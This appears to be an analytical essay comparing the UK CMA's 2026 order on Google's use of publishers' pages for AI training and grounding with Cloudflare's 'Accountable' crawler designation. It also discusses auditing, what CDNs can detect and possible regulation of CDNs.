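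An audit could test whether Cloudflare favours its own remote browser, Browser Rendering, without investigating anyone's motives. An auditor would send both this browser and a rival's to the same websites with the same tasks, and count how often each got through. Gamba and colleagues cite similar outside audits. One found that Amazon's recommendations favoured its own brands over comparable products, and others found that some questions in automated financial advisers' questionnaires had no effect on the result.

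Suppose the sites admit Cloudflare's browser on 90% of visits and the rival's on 85%. Whether the auditor should take that gap seriously depends on the number of sites. The standard error, a measure of how much the gap would vary by chance from one sample to another, is roughly:

```
√(0.90 × 0.10 / n + 0.85 × 0.15 / n)
```

Here `n` is the number of sites each browser visits. With 100 sites, the standard error is 4.7 percentage points, so a gap of five points could easily be chance. With 1,000 sites, it is 1.5 points, so the same gap is unlikely to be chance. The auditor would then need to rule out innocent causes, such as a fault in the rival's signatures or a bad reputation that its customers earned.

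Cloudflare could offer auditors its records of approvals, rejections and delistings, which would show how it treats applicants as well as visitors. The auditor should choose the tests and publish the results without needing Cloudflare's permission. An audit can't detect a private phone call from an official, so it would have to be combined with a duty to disclose government requests. The browser test needs only two accounts and a list of websites, so a university could run it without waiting for Cloudflare to agree.

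## Choosing between a company's rule and a regulator's order

In 2026 the UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) and the American company Cloudflare both tried to change how Google collects web pages. Googlebot gathers pages for search and for AI, so a newspaper that blocks it to keep its articles away from Google's AI also disappears from Google's search results. The CMA ordered Google to give website owners a choice. Cloudflare announced that it would block Googlebot on sites that refused AI training, but then reached an agreement with Google instead.

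### Why owners could not simply refuse Googlebot

AI companies train models on web pages and also use them for grounding, in which an AI system looks up a page when someone asks a question and bases its answer on what it finds.

Website owners could already keep pages out of both uses in Gemini, Google's AI assistant, by listing Google-Extended in robots.txt. Listing it did not affect the AI features in Google's search engine, such as AI Overviews and the conversational AI Mode. Some older page tags kept text out of those features, but they also removed the preview under the page's ordinary search result.

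Few site owners can risk blocking Googlebot, and Google gains from that. Cloudflare's *Google’s AI advantage* reported that Googlebot accessed about 1.8 times as many different pages as OpenAI's GPTBot, 3.3 times as many as Microsoft's Bingbot and 167 times as many as PerplexityBot. These figures cover only Cloudflare's network, and Google would probably crawl more than its rivals even if no site blocked any crawler. But the figures fit the complaint that a company with a separate training crawler gets blocked by sites that let Google in.

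### What the CMA ordered

A 2024 law allows the CMA to set conduct rules for a firm with "strategic market status", meaning substantial and entrenched market power and a strategically important position. The CMA gave Google's search business this status on 10 October 2025, which does not imply that Google broke the law. It began consulting on a draft rule on 28 January 2026 and imposed the final rule on 3 June.

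The CMA's *Publisher Conduct Requirement* (2026) requires Google to:

- let publishers withhold their pages from AI training and grounding, both in search and in other Google products
- refrain from pushing those publishers down its ordinary search results in response, in the UK or elsewhere
- explain how it uses their pages, and tell them how often people see and click on their content in AI features
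- take reasonable steps to credit sources clearly and accurately, with a way to reach the original page.

A publisher here is anyone who puts content on the web, so the rule covers an artist's portfolio as well as a newspaper.

Most of these duties took effect on 3 December 2026. Google has until 3 March 2027 to let owners withhold individual pages from grounding in search. It must report to the CMA every six months in the first year, and then annually if the CMA is satisfied.

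Google objected to parts of the draft, arguing that page-by-page controls would require constant recrawling and that a control over fine-tuning (further training that adapts a model to a task) could damage its search rankings. It later told the CMA that page-level controls were feasible within nine months and that it did not expect to need an additional control for fine-tuning.

The CMA also gave way on some points. It dropped a requirement that Google publish figures on the accuracy of its AI answers, because Google's competitors would not have to publish any. Several publishers had wanted an independent compliance report at the start, but the CMA decided against one.

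The order leaves some gaps. Google doesn't have to remove pages its models have already learned from. It may not pay another company to crawl a page the owner has withheld, but it may still get the page from an open dataset. Many publishers objected to this exception. The CMA answered that anyone can use such datasets. That is a reasonable answer to a worry about Google's market power, but it doesn't help a newspaper that wants its articles kept out of Google's models however Google obtained them.

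Some publishers also doubted they could use the new choice, because AI Overviews are so prominent that publishers might lose too many readers by opting out. They asked for rules on payment. The CMA has said it may take further measures to ensure "a fair exchange of value", but it has not set payment terms.

### Why the CMA did not order separate crawlers

Cloudflare, the BBC, Guardian Media Group and others wanted Google to run one crawler for search and another for AI. A website or its CDN could then refuse the AI crawler without having to trust Google. The CMA accepted that separate crawlers could work about as well as better controls, but rejected the proposal.

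The first was cost. Google called separation an extreme remedy, and Microsoft also thought it disproportionate. Publishers replied that a second crawler would add little to the load on their servers and that Google already ran several. The CMA responded that a small cost for each site adds up to a large one across Google's whole index. It added that Googlebot did about half of all web crawling in May 2025, while Google's image crawler did 3.3% and its remaining crawlers 4.3%, so these smaller crawlers were a poor guide to the cost of duplicating Googlebot.

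The CMA's other reason was that a second crawler would prove little, because Google's AI teams could still use its copies of every page it had collected for search. Someone would have to check Google's internal systems under either remedy.

This second argument is stronger, because the argument about cost relied partly on Google's own estimates. Publishers disputed those estimates and could not fully examine them, since the CMA left some of Google's evidence out of the published decision. But separate crawlers would have let owners see in their own records how often Google crawled their sites for AI, which the CMA decided they did not need to know.

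### Cloudflare's threat to block Googlebot

Four weeks after the CMA declined to order operators to split their mixed-use crawlers, Cloudflare tried to get them to do so by blocking the crawlers. It announced on 1 July that from 15 September it would judge a mixed-use crawler by the strictest setting that applied to any of its purposes. If a site blocked training, Cloudflare would therefore block Googlebot, Applebot and Bingbot from it entirely. Cloudflare hoped that the operators would split their crawlers over the following year, according to Search Engine Journal.

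The plan would also have affected owners who had turned on the old "Block AI bots" button and never looked at it again. That button let mixed-use crawlers through. These owners had agreed only to refuse training crawlers, so Cloudflare could hardly have claimed that they consented to leaving Google's search results.

Cloudflare also had less bargaining power than its size suggests. It serves a little under a quarter of websites, and 17% of its sites block AI training. If those sites were typical, the plan would have cost Google about 4% of the web:

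```
0.23 × 0.17 ≈ 0.04
```

Google could probably have managed without 4% of websites for a while, although the loss would have mattered more if they had included many leading newspapers. But each of those websites would have lost all its visitors from Google, Bing and Apple's search features, so many owners would have switched off the block long before Google rebuilt its crawler.

### The conditions for an "Accountable" crawler

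On 21 August Cloudflare offered the operators of mixed-use crawlers a way to avoid the block. As Lee set out, a crawler could keep reading a site for search, even if the site refused training, when its operator met four conditions:

1. It respects a "no training" preference in robots.txt.
2. It gives site owners a way to opt out of AI summaries.
3. It shows owners which of their pages it made available for training, address by address, along with figures on their search results.
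4. It can show publicly that refusing training does not hurt a site's ordinary search results.

On 15 September Cloudflare announced the "Accountable" designation, which it described as a shared model with Apple, Google and Microsoft. On sites set to Disallow, Cloudflare now admits the three companies' crawlers for search and blocks every other training crawler. It also converted existing blocks on training to this milder setting, so sites whose owners had forgotten about the old blocking button stayed in Google's search results.

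Owners can still choose a full block, but it has become riskier because, as Rijo points out, it now shuts out the three companies' crawlers completely. An owner who picks "Block" because it sounds safer than "Disallow" could disappear from most search results.

Cloudflare gave up the most, since it had wanted separate crawlers and did not get them. The first condition required little change from Google and Apple, which already honoured opt-outs from training (Southern, 2026, *Cloudflare Lets Sites Disallow AI Training Without Blocking Googlebot*).

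Microsoft had more left to do. Bing did not yet read training preferences in robots.txt, and Microsoft aimed to add this in early 2027. It apparently received the designation based on a promise. On 30 October it announced separate choices for training and grounding that let a site stay in Bing's search results, according to Schwartz (2026), in *Microsoft Bing Separates AI Training From AI Search Grounding With New Controls*. Microsoft's older page tags, NoArchive and NoCache, will stop working as an AI opt-out on 1 March 2027, so site owners who rely on them will need to switch, according to Rijo (2026), in *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out*.

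The third condition is the most doubtful. In August, Rijo found that no major operator gave owners a page-by-page account of what it had taken for training. Unless all three companies built one in under four weeks, Cloudflare either relaxed this condition or accepted promises on it too. Cloudflare says it will record good and bad practice on Cloudflare Radar, its public statistics site. It could settle the question by adding a table there with a yes or no for each company and condition.

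### Who moved Google

The order of events gives some evidence about who deserves the credit for Google's new controls.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 28 January 2026 | CMA publishes its draft rule |
| 11 February | A Google executive describes a separate opt-out from AI Overviews as a major engineering project |
| 18 March | Google tells the CMA that it is developing one |
| 3 June | CMA imposes the rule, and Google begins testing a switch for whole sites |
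| 1 July | Cloudflare announces that it will block mixed-use crawlers |
| 15 September | Cloudflare announces the "Accountable" designation |
| 30 October | Google agrees to read a shared opt-out from training |

Google announced its controls in March, in its formal response to the CMA's consultation. That was more than three months before Cloudflare's threat, so the threat can't have caused the opt-out from AI Overviews. The CMA probably did, at least in part. Google may also have hoped that offering a control early would persuade the CMA not to order separate crawlers. The CMA did not order them, but, to Google's disadvantage, it then cited the announcement as a sign that such controls would not be very burdensome.

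Google had other reasons to act. In December 2025 the European Commission opened a competition investigation into whether Google's use of publishers' pages and YouTube videos for AI imposes unfair terms on publishers and video makers, and whether Google gives itself access to content that rival AI companies can't get. The Commission can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order changes across the EU, a much larger market than the UK. The CMA listed the case among the foreign developments it would follow. Because both authorities were looking at the same conduct, nobody outside Google can say how much each influenced its decision.

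Cloudflare had some influence before July. It had blocked AI crawlers by default on new sites since 2025, and it gave the CMA evidence and arguments in the consultation. Its clearest success may be with Microsoft, because the CMA's order does not apply to Bing. Microsoft's plan to read training preferences in robots.txt became public alongside Cloudflare's designation. But Microsoft joined other companies in backing the shared opt-out six weeks later, so it may have been planning the change anyway.

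On this evidence, the regulator did more than Cloudflare to change what Google offers. Cloudflare did more to get existing opt-outs used, because it wrote them into robots.txt for site owners who would never have done so themselves.

### The order and the designation side by side

| | CMA's order | Cloudflare's designation |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Eight months from designating Google to the order, and six more before most duties applied | Eleven weeks from the threat to the agreement |
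| Territory | AI answers shown to users in the UK, whichever country the publisher is in | Sites on Cloudflare's network, anywhere in the world |
| Who was heard | Google, rivals, publishers and trade groups, in a public consultation | Apple, Google and Microsoft, with no public consultation announced |
| Proof of compliance | Google's reports, which the CMA can check by demanding information | Public tracking of crawlers, and what the operators disclose |
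| Penalty | A fine of up to 10% of worldwide turnover | Loss of access to sites that refuse training |
| Reversibility | The CMA can change or revoke it, and Google can ask a tribunal to review it | Cloudflare can change it at any time, and each owner can change a setting at once |

Cloudflare got a result much faster than the regulator, but website owners may not benefit from it much sooner. Microsoft aims to read the new preferences in early 2027, and Google has until March 2027 to offer page-level controls. Much of the timing in both cases depends on engineering work, which a faster enforcer can do little to speed up.

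A fine and a block also hurt different companies. Only Google pays a fine, but a block on Googlebot hurts the newspaper at once and may hurt Google only slightly, which is largely why Cloudflare's threat was hard to carry out. Blocking a crawler used only for training is different, because the newspaper loses few readers while the crawler's operator loses access to its pages.

The consultation changed the UK rule. Publishers pointed out that the draft did not cover fine-tuning within search, and the CMA added it. The CMA also recognised that publishers might fear retaliation in other countries for opting out in the UK, so it added a ban on such retaliation. It published the main arguments, named most of the organisations that made them and explained why it rejected the ones it did not accept. Cloudflare's August conditions address some of the same complaints, but the public can't tell who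 asked for them or why the company settled for less than separate crawlers three weeks later.

Cloudflare's designation can apply in more countries than a CMA order, which cannot require anything for a reader in Canada, for example. Cloudflare's second condition, a way to opt out of AI summaries, is not limited to any country, so it could help spread a choice that the CMA secured only for the UK. Google could also choose to offer the opt-out everywhere, since running different systems for different countries has costs.

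### What a CDN cannot see

When Googlebot fetches an article from a site that disallows training, Cloudflare records one request, which looks the same whether Google only indexes the article or also trains a model on it. Cloudflare can check whether a crawler obeys robots.txt and slows down when a server signals it to. It began doing this continuously for verified bots in October, as described in its *Continuous accountability for Verified bots* (2026). These checks don't cover what happens to the page after the visit.

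A publisher could look for outside evidence that a company had trained on its pages. It could put invented facts on a few pages marked as off limits for training, and later ask the company's model about them with web access switched off. If the model reproduced the facts, the company would need to explain how, though it might have got them from a copy on another site. Failure to reproduce them would prove very little, because models don't retain most of the individual pages they are trained on.

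The CMA can require Google to hand over documents, commission a report from an outside expert and open an investigation. For now, it will rely mostly on Google's own reports. If the CMA uses its stronger powers only after it suspects a breach, it could miss one that leaves no outward sign. A single surprise check of one Gemini model's training data against a list of pages whose owners had opted out would reassure publishers more than several years of Google's reports.

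Both enforcers have promised owners that opting out will not harm their search rankings. Owners will be able to test this more easily once page-level controls arrive. A newspaper could choose 1,000 similar articles, withhold a random half from AI answers, and compare how the two halves rank in ordinary results. It should compare rankings rather than total visits, because the withheld articles will lose any clicks that AI answers would have brought.

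### What a regulator cannot reach

The CMA's order binds only Google, so it doesn't restrict Bytespider, Perplexity or unidentified scrapers. The International Centre for Law and Economics told the CMA that this would create two tiers, in which Google needed publishers' consent for grounding while other AI developers had to follow only ordinary copyright law. The CMA replied that its powers address Google's market position. That is legally correct, but a site owner who wants to keep pages out of AI systems in general still needs something that works against other scrapers.

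A regulator also rarely deals with a single request or page. When publishers asked for a formal way to complain about AI answers that credit the wrong source, the CMA refused because it thought this would be more onerous than necessary. Google's index covers several billion websites, and Google might have had to act on complaints from a substantial share of them. A publisher with a problem can instead use Google's thumbs-down button or withdraw the page.

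Cloudflare decides how to handle each request as it arrives, whoever sent it. The tests of its detection showed that it can be wrong, but it can act on the night an unknown crawler starts copying a newspaper's archive, whereas the crawler would have finished by the time a regulator had opened a case.

### Law that sets the rule and companies that apply it

Combining the two makes sense because a CDN can detect the visit and a regulator can examine what happens afterwards. The EU has gone furthest in doing so for AI training. In July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice that turns the AI Act's duty to have a policy on copyright opt-outs into more specific steps.

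Companies that sign the code's copyright chapter commit to:

- write a copyright policy and keep it up to date
- avoid getting round paywalls and other technical barriers when they crawl
- use crawlers that read and follow robots.txt, and respect other suitable machine-readable opt-outs
- reduce the risk that their models reproduce protected works
- name a contact for complaints from rightsholders.

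The EU code's chapter also addresses the dispute over mixed-use crawlers. It encourages, but does not require, signatories that run a search engine to make sure that a site's refusal of AI training does not directly harm its place in the search index. The CMA imposed a similar requirement on Google.

If a French newspaper that uses Cloudflare chooses Disallow, Cloudflare adds the names of training crawlers to the newspaper's robots.txt. That refusal has legal weight, and a signatory has promised to follow it. If the signatory's crawler takes the articles anyway, Cloudflare's records show when, and the newspaper knows whom to contact. The Commission's AI Office, which supervises these developers, can ask how the company trained its model and fine it up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

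The newspaper shouldn't expect the AI Office to settle its case. Under the AI Act, the office should check whether a developer has a proper copyright policy, without assessing each work for copyright compliance. The newspaper would have to sue to recover any losses. Signing the code of practice is voluntary. Meta declined in 2025, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Both companies still have to obey the AI Act, but they can choose another way to show that they comply.

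The shared opt-out that Google, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed to read could strengthen this arrangement. Site owners now have to list each company's training crawler separately (Cornelißen, 2026, *Gemeinsames robots.txt-Signal gegen KI-Training*), and the list goes out of date. A law or code can refer to one agreed line much more easily than to a changing list of names. A CDN could add that line for customers who refuse training, and a regulator could ask each company to prove that it complies.

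Regulators could also make more use of what CDNs record. The CMA can collect information from organisations other than Google when it checks compliance. If Google reported that it had not obtained withheld pages through a supplier, the CMA could ask Google for a list of its data suppliers and ask Cloudflare whether any of those suppliers' crawlers had visited the pages. A match would give the CMA a supplier to investigate, though it would not prove that Google bought the content.

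### Law that supervises the companies

Combining a company's rule with a regulator's order makes a CDN's decisions more important, which strengthens the case for supervising the CDN as well. Existing competition regimes were built for much larger firms. The UK law applies only to groups with turnover of more than £25 billion worldwide or £1 billion in the UK. Cloudflare's revenue was about $2 billion in 2025, so the CMA cannot use this law to tell Cloudflare how to treat Googlebot, although it can use it to tell Google how to treat publishers. The EU's rules on explaining decisions and hearing complaints also don't cover a CDN's decision to block a crawler.

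A narrower law could require any CDN above a certain share of websites to publish its conditions for a status such as "Accountable", apply them to every operator, and give a regulator the evidence behind each decision. The law would not decide which crawlers to admit. A small search company that also trains a model needs such a law most. It has to meet the same four conditions as Google, but it can't currently see what Google supplied to meet them or know whether Cloudflare would accept a promise from a little-known company.

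Under such a law, the CDN would need staff to keep and explain its records. This may be harder for Cloudflare's smaller competitors than for Cloudflare, so the threshold should be high enough to exempt them. A regulator with access to the CDN's decisions might be tempted to influence them, so the law would have to forbid it from asking a CDN to admit or refuse a particular operator. The regulator could instead review a random sample of decisions each year and publish how often similar operators got different answers.
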